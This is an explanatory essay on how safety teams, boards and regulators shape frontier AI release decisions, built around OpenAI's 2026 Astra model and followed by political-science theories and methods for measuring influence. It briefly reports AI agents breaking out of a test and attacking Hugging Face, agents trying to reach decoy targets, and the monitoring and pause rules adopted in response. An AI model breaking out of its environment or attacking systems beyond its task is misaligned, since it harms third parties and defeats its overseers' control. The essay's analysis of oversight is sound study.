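# How internal safety teams and regulators shape frontier AI decisions and agendas

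## The actors and the decisions at stake

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. This small group of companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Musk has promised to rename SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Their leaders decide what a model learns to do, who may use it and when it goes on sale. The companies' own safety staff, regulators with legal powers and government offices that test models all try to influence those decisions. They also try to influence which questions come up for decision at all, since a company will not delay a release over a risk that nobody has raised.

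The release is the decision that the public notices. By then the company has already taken most of the others.

### From plan to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published an unusual amount about the steps that led to its release. Nearly all of this information is OpenAI's own account, and other companies arrange the steps differently.

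A model starts as a plan for its size, skills and computing power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides what follows into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Planning is not one of these stages, so managers choose what to build before the first review.

The next decision is whether to start, continue or hold a training run. A "pause" at a frontier company seldom means that all runs stop, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI started, continued and held runs. In July its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest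 models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller runs went ahead under tighter controls.

What counts as a reason to stop depends partly on the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it measures, at what level it acts and who decides. OpenAI has two. The older one, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets thresholds that it labels High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

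- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-protected real-world systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when it has only a broad goal to work from.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold for critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

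OpenAI wrote its newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. If the risk that remains after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy the model until further measures bring it down to that level. Company staff judge what is acceptable by weighing all the evidence together, so the decision depends a good deal on which staff make it.

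*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. For example, an engineer might use an unreleased model to work on the company's own software. At OpenAI, internal deployment begins when employees use a model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November post. Stix and colleagues argued that the most capable systems will always exist inside the companies first, and that some may never leave. A rule that applies only when a product reaches customers would not cover systems while they are used only internally.

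Before a model moves to its next stage, someone has to argue that it is safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument in a structured form, with evidence for each claim. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases. A simple one, constructed here from evidence OpenAI published about Astra and not taken from the company's files, might argue that staff can be allowed to use Astra with tools because it is unlikely to attack systems outside its task and because automated monitors would stop it if it tried. A test with decoy targets supports the first claim. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra did so in none. This structure makes the argument easier to challenge. For example, the test imitated a single benchmark, and a clean result is weak evidence about how Astra behaves over weeks of ordinary office work.

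The next decision is external release, which is rarely a plain yes or no. OpenAI released Astra with limits, and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from everyone else. In tests of attempts to talk it into disallowed cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who loses the argument over whether to release a model can still get much of what they want through these settings.

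The company also decides what to tell the public. It does this mainly through the system card, a published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for Astra opened with the finding that the model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, then described the protections OpenAI had added, including stricter isolation during development and encryption of saved copies of the model. Companies also choose when to release bad news. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of break-outs by AI agents weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

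All of this costs money, and somebody decides how many people and how much computing power safety work gets. In August OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varied widely by type of work. It gave no figure for staff. A safety team can convince a company that monitoring is needed and still not get it if nobody pays for the extra computing. When OpenAI had to move halted projects into more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended).

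### Who has a part in these decisions

Company leadership, meaning the chief executive and senior managers, makes every decision described above. The board of directors oversees leadership and can overrule it; at OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does this. Internal safety teams find, measure and try to reduce the risks of the company's models. At OpenAI, senior people from these teams sit on the Safety Advisory Group.

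The group is advisory, as its title indicates. It can recommend that the company deploy a model, test it further or protect it better, and its guidance then goes to leadership "for final decisions", in the words of OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Approval belongs to whoever can give a binding refusal, and that power does not always follow seniority. The company's most senior safety experts can only recommend against a release, while on-call staff can halt a run. Under the monitoring rules of August, a top-priority alert pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

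Outside the companies, the most important distinction is between a regulator and a government testing office. A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. A testing office evaluates models, usually by agreement with the developer, and cannot block a release. In 2025, Stix and colleagues listed the EU AI Office in the same footnote as the British and American institutes, as new bodies concerned with assessing AI, but that grouping is now outdated.

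The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. It can then evaluate a model itself, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. National authorities enforce the EU's AI Act for most other AI systems.

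The UK AI Security Institute studies and tests frontier models but has no licensing power. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

Its American counterpart has been renamed twice. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. NIST (2025), the federal standards institute that houses it, listed the change among its announcements that June. In 2026 it became CAISSI. The extra "S" comes from "Super Intelligence", which President Trump ordered federal agencies to use in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, though the technology and the legal definition stayed the same.

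CAISSI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that by May 2026 CAISSI had agreements with five developers and had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the limits of its role in 2025, saying "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

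The centre's standing is shaky. As of November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had informally become the centre's superior. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

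Regulators differ from government testers in that they can penalise a company for refusing to cooperate. A developer that ignores a formal request from the EU AI Office risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while one that turns CAISSI away breaks no law. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other trusted partners, and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. In August the White House announced that it had finished the framework for this testing, but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A bill now before Congress would make such reviews compulsory and assign them to the National Security Agency.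 Deployment would then generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, giving the tester a role much closer to a regulator's.

American states have taken on some of this role. California requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and in November its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write that more states may follow, and faster than Congress. Sector regulators, such as the American road safety agency that crash-tests cars, have real power over products in their field, but they have power over a frontier model only when somebody builds it into one of those products.

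Two newer arrivals have advisory parts so far. Outside assessors such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have begun to work with internal access at OpenAI. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has 120 days to produce recommendations. It is also following up a voluntary accord that the large developers signed in September. They have promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee to oversee the teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

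The table shows the formal powers each main actor has over each decision. The entries for the board and the safety team are based on OpenAI's published arrangements and the ordinary powers of a company board. For a safety team, "delay" means that work waits for the team's review or stops when the team raises an alert.

| Actor | Training run | Internal deployment | External release | Safeguards and access | What to publish | Staff and compute |
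|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Decides | Decides | Decides | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| Board | See, forbid | See, forbid | See, forbid | See, forbid | See, forbid | See, forbid |
| Safety team | See, advise, delay | See, advise, delay | See, advise, delay | See, advise | See, advise | Advise |
| EU AI Office | See on request | See in part | See, delay or forbid in the EU | See, order changes | Order some items | See in part |
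| UK AI Security Institute | No regular role | No regular role | See and advise, by agreement | See and advise, by agreement | None | None |
| CAISSI | No regular role | No regular role | See and advise, by agreement | See and advise, by agreement | None | None |
| State regulators | Sue | See in part, sue | Sue | Sue | Order some items | None |
| Sector regulators | None | None | Forbid in own sector | Order changes in own sector | None | None |

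Below the first two rows, the most common entries are "see" and "advise", which could mean a lot of influence or none. OpenAI delayed Astra, and its safety staff had a formal role in the process. But the company's own agents had just attacked another firm while its customers, its lawyers and several governments watched, and it might have slowed down regardless of what its advisers recommended. It is therefore unclear from this case whether a formal role changes the outcome.

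## What influence and agenda-setting power mean

Knowing whether safety staff changed OpenAI's decision on Astra would require comparing it with the decision OpenAI would have made without them. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about how to make such comparisons. They had city councils and the US Senate in mind, but most of what they worked out applies to companies too.

### Influence as a change in probability

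In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, gave the definition from which most later writers start. A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl measured the amount of power, M, by subtracting one probability from another:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

If a company's leadership postpones a release with a probability of 0.7 after a written warning from its safety team and 0.4 without one, the warning's influence is the difference, 0.3. The 0.4 matters as much as the difference, because it means that more than half of the postponements that follow a warning would have happened anyway.

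M ranges from 1 to −1. At zero, the team has no power over the decision, however often it warns. Dahl's example of a negative value is a son who would have stayed at home on Saturday but goes swimming because his father asks him to mow the lawn. A safety team with a reputation for false alarms could likewise make an outcome less likely by asking for it.

The number applies only to one kind of response, which Dahl called the scope of the power. A team with a score of 0.3 over release dates may have no power over training budgets, and Dahl saw no satisfying way to combine different scopes into one score. He also required A to act before B responds. In one of his illustrations, a company's president seems to be in charge because he announces every new policy and is obeyed at once, but the head of sales had proposed each policy to him first.

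Filling in the formula by counting cases can overstate a safety team's influence. Suppose leadership postponed seven of the ten releases that the team warned about, and four of the ten that it did not. The difference is 0.3 again, but the team probably warned about the most dangerous models, and leadership could see some of that danger for itself. If leadership would have postponed six of the first ten without a warning, the warnings made a difference of only 0.1. That smaller figure is the counterfactual influence, the difference between the actual decision and the one that leadership would have made without the team. Dahl deliberately avoided the argument about whether power is a kind of cause, but anyone who wants to know what a safety team achieves has to address it. He admitted that researchers would rarely have the observations his measure needs, but kept the measure as a standard for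 judging the rougher methods they would have to use, which the next section covers.

### Influence without a visible act

Sometimes B changes its behaviour before A does anything. An engineer drops a risky feature because she expects the safety team to object, and the team never hears of it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions. It doesn't fit Dahl's original formula, because there is no warning and so no w. According to David Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl changed his definition in 1976 partly for this reason, so that A's preferences could count as the source of the change in B's behaviour. One then compares how likely the engineer is to keep the feature if the team dislikes it with how likely she is to keep it if the team doesn't care.

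The same rule can also make an actor look stronger than it is. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the example of a president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. Congress passes them all, but this does not show that he has power over it. Similarly, a safety team can get every request approved by asking only for what leadership will happily grant.

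Anticipated reactions are too easy to claim as an explanation. Any cautious choice in a company might come from fear of the safety team, a regulator, the newspapers or a large customer, or just from the engineer's own good sense. People also misjudge what others want. Bachrach and Baratz noted that someone may grudgingly give way and find out later that the other side never intended to punish anyone. A convincing case needs evidence that the engineer had planned the feature, expected a particular objection and dropped the plan because of it. An early design and a message to a colleague might be enough, but the absence of the feature is not enough by itself.

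### Issues that never reach a decision

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl tested his ideas in New Haven, Connecticut, by counting who had started successful proposals and who had vetoed other people's. He found that different people had the most influence in different fields. Bachrach and Baratz objected in 1962 that such a count covers only questions that reached a decision. They argued that people can also use power to keep a question from coming up, which they called its second "face".

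They called this nondecision-making, the practice of using prevailing values, rules and procedures to confine decisions to safe issues. One of their examples came from a study of a small American town that the study called Springdale. The town's school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals and that it settled everything by unanimous vote. They kept quiet, so nobody had to turn them down. A company could keep other concerns from being raised in the same way, with a launch checklist that has a deadline and covers only cyberattacks and biological weapons.

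Critics replied that nobody can observe a nondecision because it is a non-event. Raymond Wolfinger made this case at length in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), pointing out that no one, including the people who had invented the term, had done field research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept, which requires data that are hard or impossible to get.

Bachrach and Baratz reasonably answered that although a nondecision is invisible, researchers can observe the grievance and the obstacle, and study how the obstacle stops the grievance. As Steven Lukes recounts in *Power: A Radical View*, their later book defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. This definition makes research easier, because acts such as refusing a slot on the agenda or telling a colleague to drop the matter can leave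 traces. It also narrows the idea by excluding cases like Springdale, where administrators gave up without anyone refusing them.

*The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by the political scientist Matthew Crenson, compares Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago introduced controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed part of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary and for years hardly had to say anything about pollution. Silence on an issue can therefore be evidence of power, but only if someone wanted the issue raised, or plausibly would have, and something stood in the way. The evidence is much stronger if the issue did come up in a similar place without that obstacle.

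Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had stopped too soon because they still looked for a grievance. People may have none because others have shaped what they want and what they take their interests to be. *Lukes on power* (2010), a commentary on his book, quotes his claim that the most effective use of power is "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place". For example, if a company's new safety staff all learned from older colleagues that good safety people find a way to ship, after a year they might never think of asking for a delay, and they wouldn't feel silenced. Officials who have dealt with an industry for long enough can come to see its interests as the public's, which is one route to regulatory capture.

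The standard objection came from another political scientist, Nelson Polsby. If a researcher may decide what other people's "real" interests are, he can attribute any disagreement with him to false consciousness, and no evidence can prove him wrong. Lukes still maintains that such claims are testable. One could ask, for example, whether the same staff begin to want delays after they have worked elsewhere or seen test results that their managers withheld. In 1974 he defined power as affecting people against their interests, but in the 2005 second edition he called that a mistake, because one can also be powerful by serving other people's interests. He also accepted that everyone has several interests, which often conflict.

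Baldwin uses that last concession to challenge Lukes. The steelworkers of Gary wanted both clean air and jobs, and Lukes's argument about them holds only if they could have had both. Safety staff at a frontier company may own shares in it, believe in its products and fear what it is building, all at the same time. If they want to release a model, that may be their own considered view. Claims that a company has shaped its staff's idea of their interests therefore need strong evidence, and I expect few of them to have it.

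Baldwin also argues that Dahl's general definition covered all of this from the start, and that the famous dispute was about how to measure power in New Haven. This seems right, because w in the formula can stand for leaving an item off an agenda or for years of training new recruits. In such cases, though, it is harder to find the probability of the same outcome if A had not done w.

### How an issue gets its chance

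Agenda-setting power also includes getting decision-makers to consider an issue. The best-known account of how this happens is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington about health and transport to find out why an idea that has been around for years suddenly gets attention.

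Kingdon described three streams that develop more or less separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that calls for action, for example because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. The political stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, public mood and pressure from organised groups. A proposal has its best chance when the streams meet, that is, when people are worried about a problem, a workable answer exists, and those in charge have a reason to act. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and he used the term policy entrepreneurs for people who wait for one with a proposal ready.

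Windows for adopting new safeguards are short because leaders' attention soon fades. After an incident, leaders want to announce something within days or weeks, but a decent safeguard can take months to design and test, so anyone who already has a design can offer it as the answer. Leaders lose interest once they feel the announcement has dealt with the matter, the costs become clear, or the next crisis arrives. A better proposal that comes months later is then ignored.

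In Dahl's terms, the incident changes both probabilities. Suppose that before it, leadership would adopt closer monitoring of its AI agents with a probability of 0.10 if the safety team proposed it and 0.05 if not. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.30. The team's influence has risen from 0.05 to 0.50, although its proposal is the same. The incident has also made leadership more likely to act without a proposal from the team.

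OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company's stricter monitoring rules followed in August. This sequence fits Kingdon's account, but to show that the account explains it, a researcher would need to know whether staff had drafted such rules before July and failed to get them approved.

Kingdon's theory is much better at explaining past changes than at predicting new ones, because people tend to recognise a window only after a change has gone through it, and they forget the incidents that led to nothing. Kingdon was also describing Washington, where different people look after problems, proposals and politics. In a company, the same few executives may decide what counts as a problem, pick the answer and set the mood, so the streams are less separate and a window opens largely when those executives want it to.

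### Who writes the proposal

Getting safeguards onto the agenda doesn't settle which safeguards leadership will vote on. In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal published a model of this problem based on school budgets. A school board proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget goes to a default level fixed in advance. The board wants to spend more than the typical voter does. Romer and Rosenthal showed that the board can get a larger budget than that voter prefers, and that it gets the largest one when the default is terrible for voters.

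In a simple example, safeguards are rated from 0 to 10. Leadership prefers a 4 and the safety team prefers a 9. Leadership considers a level above 4 as bad as one equally far below it. The team makes one proposal, and leadership must accept it or take the default.

If leadership says no, the outcome stays at the default of 0, four points from the 4 it wants. It will therefore accept anything from 0 to 8, since everything in that range is at least as close to 4. The team would like 9, but leadership would refuse that, so the team proposes 8. Leadership is indifferent between 8 and 0, but the usual assumption is that it says yes. If it didn't, the team could offer 7.9.

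If the default is 3, rejecting a proposal leaves leadership only one point from its preferred outcome, so it accepts only proposals from 3 to 5, and the team gets 5. The table shows two more defaults.

| Default | Leadership's distance from its ideal if it says no | What leadership accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 only | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 |

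If leadership can amend the proposal, it will replace whatever the team wrote with 4. The team's advantage came entirely from the rule that nobody else could edit the text.

The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. If leadership minds extra safeguards twice as much as missing ones, the team can get only 6 when the default is 0. The team also has to know what leadership wants. If it asks for 8.5 when the limit is 8, it ends up with 0, so the default that lets the team get the most also leaves it worst off if it misjudges the limit.

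Inside a company, leadership hardly ever faces a pure take-it-or-leave-it proposal, because it employs the safety team and can send a proposal back for revision. At OpenAI, the safety advisers recommend and leadership decides, which is the version of the game that ends at 4. The team can still do better by changing what leadership wants, for instance because only the team understands the test results. That kind of real authority comes up later.

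Some situations come close, though. A week before a launch, the team may have tested only one set of safeguards. Leadership can ask for another set, but that would take a month, so in practice it chooses between the tested set and a delay. A safety framework that forbids release without sufficient safeguards has a similar effect because it makes "no release" the default, which leadership may dislike as much as having no safeguards. Leadership can usually rewrite the framework but not the law, so an order from the EU AI Office to change a model or lose the European market comes closer, even if lawyers on both sides have negotiated the wording first.

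Staff outside the safety team can also draft the proposal that leadership considers. Suppose product managers want safeguards at level 2 and bring leadership a finished launch plan at that level. The alternative is to wait for a full set of safeguards, at level 8. Leadership wants level 4, which is closer to 2 than to 8, so it accepts the plan and the managers get the level they wanted.

### Three invented cases

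Suppose a safety team warns that a new model is too good at writing malicious code, and leadership postpones the release by a month. If leadership had already decided to postpone because the data centre was not ready, and the probability of a delay was 0.95 with or without the warning, then M is zero. Bachrach and Baratz describe a similar case, in which a sentry points his gun at a man and shouts "Halt". The man stops, but the gun makes no difference because he is a trained soldier who always obeys sentries.

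The philosopher Brian Barry would have called the team lucky. In *Power and Luck*, Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund (2005) explain that Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you try. Here luck is 0.95, so decisiveness can't be more than 0.05. But Barry measured power by how much opposition an actor could overcome, and this leadership offered none. The same team might have won against a leadership that was desperate to launch, but we can't tell from one decision that met no opposition.

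Ten decisions in a row that favor the safety team need more explanation than one. Lukes and Haglund object that attributing such outcomes to luck keeps people from asking why the same people keep getting what they want. The team may have spent years teaching leadership to worry about malicious code, and so had its influence long before the ten decisions. Perhaps leadership hired people who already agreed with it. Or the team may have learned to predict what leadership will do and warns accordingly. Dahl called a senator who always votes with the expected majority a chameleon, and admitted that his own method of ranking senators' influence by their votes would put a perfect chameleon at the top.

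A safety committee can influence releases without ever using its veto, because power, as Lukes says, is a capacity and may never need exercising. Suppose a company gives its safety committee the right to block any release, and the committee blocks none in five years. Suppose also that the share of launch plans managers submit with weak safeguards has fallen from half to a fifth since the committee was created. If nothing else has changed, the veto has lowered the probability of a weak plan by 0.3, though a tally of decisions would put the committee's influence at zero.

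Five years without a veto are just as consistent with a committee that approves whatever it sees. Whether the veto influenced managers depends mostly on what they believed. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a threat works only if the person threatened knows what the other side expects, would mind the penalty, would rather give way than suffer it, and believes that it will come. Managers who couldn't say what the committee would block, or who joked about it, were under little threat. Threats that nobody carries out also lose force over time, so an unused veto is better evidence of influence in its first year than in its fifth, unless managers were visibly changing their plans throughout.

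A company might test its models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons but give nobody the job of finding out whether long conversations with a model make lonely people worse off. Without results, nobody writes a warning, leadership never discusses the subject, and the company releases the model. Dahl's method in New Haven, which tallied whose proposals were adopted or blocked, would record nothing here because nobody made a proposal.

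Whether this is power depends on how the gap came about. If a researcher asked three times for money to study it, and each time her manager told her to wait until after the next launch, it is a documented nondecision. If she never asked because she knew what had happened to colleagues who did, it is closer to Springdale, and one would have to interview her to find out. If she would once have called this a safety problem but has learned at the company to see it as the marketing department's concern, it is the kind of case Lukes describes, which is hard to prove.

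It may also be that nobody thought of measuring the risk. Bachrach and Baratz would not rule out power even then, since they think people can unknowingly keep an issue off the agenda by supporting the usual procedures. But if every gap in a company's knowledge counts as somebody's power, the word stops being useful. The gap still matters a great deal for what the company decides. It should be called someone's influence only if there is evidence that a person wanted the risk measured, or would have if they had known what others in the company knew, and that something other people did or maintained hindered this.

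## How influence on these decisions can be observed

Such evidence rarely comes out of a private company unprompted. The methods for finding it come mostly from research on lobbying, where many groups want something from a government and several claim credit when it acts. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compared the main methods and concluded that some tend to overstate influence and others to understate it, so the choice of method can determine the conclusion.

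### Disputes and reputations

A researcher could apply Dahl's New Haven method to launches over which safety staff and product managers disagreed, recording who objected, when, and who got their way. But outsiders hear of few such disputes, and those few are unusual. Dür points out that case studies of lobbying tend to cover the most heated decisions, because those attract public attention. At an AI company, these would be the launches that ended in a resignation or a newspaper story. A safety team on good terms with the engineers might settle most disagreements informally, and the researcher would never count them.

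A quicker method is to ask people who has influence. Researchers can ask organisations about their own influence or that of their peers, or they can ask outside experts. Insiders can take undocumented private conversations into account. But their answers measure what people believe about influence, and they often have reasons to misrepresent it. When Dür and a colleague studied European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. A head of safety might likewise exaggerate her influence to a worried public and play it down in front of a chief executive who hates being pushed. Outside experts have less at stake, but they tend to remember one famous case or repeat the prevailing view.

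### Comparing what people wanted with what happened

Another method, preference attainment, compares each actor's stated preferences with the outcome. It has dominated recent research on lobbying, according to *Studying preference attainment using spatial models*. Researchers can apply it to hundreds of decisions. They don't need to know how anyone exerted pressure, so the method can detect influence exerted in secret.

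It also counts luck as success, as in the invented case of the unfinished data centre. It can miss real influence too. If managers had proposed scrapping a test and the safety team saved half of it, the team was influential even though it got less than it wanted. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that assessments of lobbyists' success differ depending on whether researchers take into account the default outcome, or reversion point. A simple tally also ignores how much people care about each issue. Dür gives the example of a group that wins on only 20% of issues, which may be all the issues it considers important. And people who expect to bargain often ask for more than they want, so their stated preferences are a poor yardstick.

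*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) checked whether these methods agree by applying them to the same 312 groups and companies with an interest in Swiss energy policy. Each rated its own influence on a six-point scale and listed others it considered influential. Where an organisation had responded to either of two government consultations, the researchers also compared its response with what parliament adopted.

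The self-ratings agreed modestly with the reputations, but the reputations and the outcomes showed no common trend. More than half of the organisations were never named as influential, yet across all the consultation answers, parliament did what the organisation wanted 61% of the time. Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential and were named more often by others, but were slightly less likely to get what they wanted, perhaps because organisations spend most when they expect to lose. Money therefore appears to buy influence if a researcher measures influence by reputation, but not if they measure it by outcomes. A safety team could likewise have a company-wide reputation for power and still lose most of its arguments.

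Researchers can get closer to the cause by comparing successive drafts. In one study that Dür describes, Schneider and Baltz looked at 15 proposals by the European Commission and measured how far governments moved towards each interest group between their first position and their final one:

Influence = |group's ideal − first position| − |group's ideal − final position|

If the safety team wants 9 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of safeguards, the first launch plan has 3 and the final plan has 6, the score is 6 − 3 = 3. The score doesn't show who caused the movement, since lawyers or a large customer may have pushed for the same change. It also misses influence that came before the first plan. If managers started at 6 because they expected the team to object, and the plan stays at 6, the score is zero. A mention of someone's comment in the final text doesn't prove that the comment changed it,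 either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 American federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

AI companies seldom publish drafts of launch plans, but they publish successive versions of their safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they come close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A researcher can compare versions to establish when and how the wording changed, but not whether the safety team opposed the change, proposed it or heard about it afterwards.

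### Testing rival explanations

Process tracing is the method best suited to studying a single decision. The researcher reconstructs the steps that led to the decision and tests rival explanations against dated evidence. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group she credited with helping to pass the Single European Act. She showed that the group had access to decision-makers, that its ideas appeared in their decisions, and that the timing was consistent with its influence.

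All of that might also be true of a group that made no difference, so the researcher has to ask how well other explanations fit the same evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017) do this with probabilities in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*. They give each explanation a prior, which is its probability before the evidence comes in. They then estimate the likelihood of each piece of evidence, which is its probability if that explanation were true. To get each explanation's new probability, they multiply its prior by the likelihoods and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

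In a hypothetical case, a company releases a model a month late. A researcher assumes for now that exactly one of three things caused the delay: a safety finding, a government warning or unfinished engineering. She has no reason to favour any of them, so she gives each a prior of 1/3.

She first finds a memo in which the safety team reports a dangerous test result and asks for a delay. The team wrote it before the company had any contact with the government about the model. Such a memo is fairly likely (0.6) if a safety finding caused the delay. It is less likely if the cause was a government warning (0.2) or engineering (0.1), though safety teams do write memos about plenty of launches that slip for other reasons. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the prior of 1/3 gives 0.200, 0.067 and 0.033, which add up to 0.300. Dividing each product by 0.300 gives updated probabilities of 0.67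 for a safety finding, 0.22 for a government warning and 0.11 for engineering.

Then she finds an older supplier notice showing that the engineering schedule had slipped before the safety team wrote anything. She estimates the probability of finding such a notice at 0.6 if engineering caused the delay and 0.1 otherwise.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of memo | After memo | Likelihood of notice | After both |
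|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety finding | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Government warning | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Unfinished engineering | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

If she had stopped at the memo, she would have credited the safety team. This mistake is easy to make because a safety team will keep its memo and may be glad to share it, while hardly anyone thinks to ask for a supplier's notice.

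The calculation assumes that, under each explanation, finding one document doesn't change the probability of finding the other. This may well be false. The safety team might have heard about the late delivery and asked for a delay because it knew one was coming anyway. In that case, given the notice, the memo's likelihood under the engineering explanation would be higher, perhaps 0.4 instead of 0.1. With that change alone, the probabilities become 0.19 for the safety finding, 0.06 for the government warning and 0.75 for engineering.

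The analysis is harder if the release slipped for two reasons at once. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating a combination as a separate explanation and starting again with new priors. If the researcher adds "safety finding and engineering together", gives each of the four explanations a prior of 1/4, and sets the likelihood of both documents under the new explanation at 0.6, its posterior probability is 0.72. The safety finding alone and engineering alone get 0.12 each, and the government warning gets 0.04.

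Even that doesn't show whether the decision would have been different without the safety team. The late delivery might have delayed the launch by a month anyway, or leadership might have been able to launch on time to fewer customers and decided against it because of the finding. The memo and the notice are equally consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, the researcher needs evidence such as a plan for a smaller launch that leadership dropped after reading the memo.

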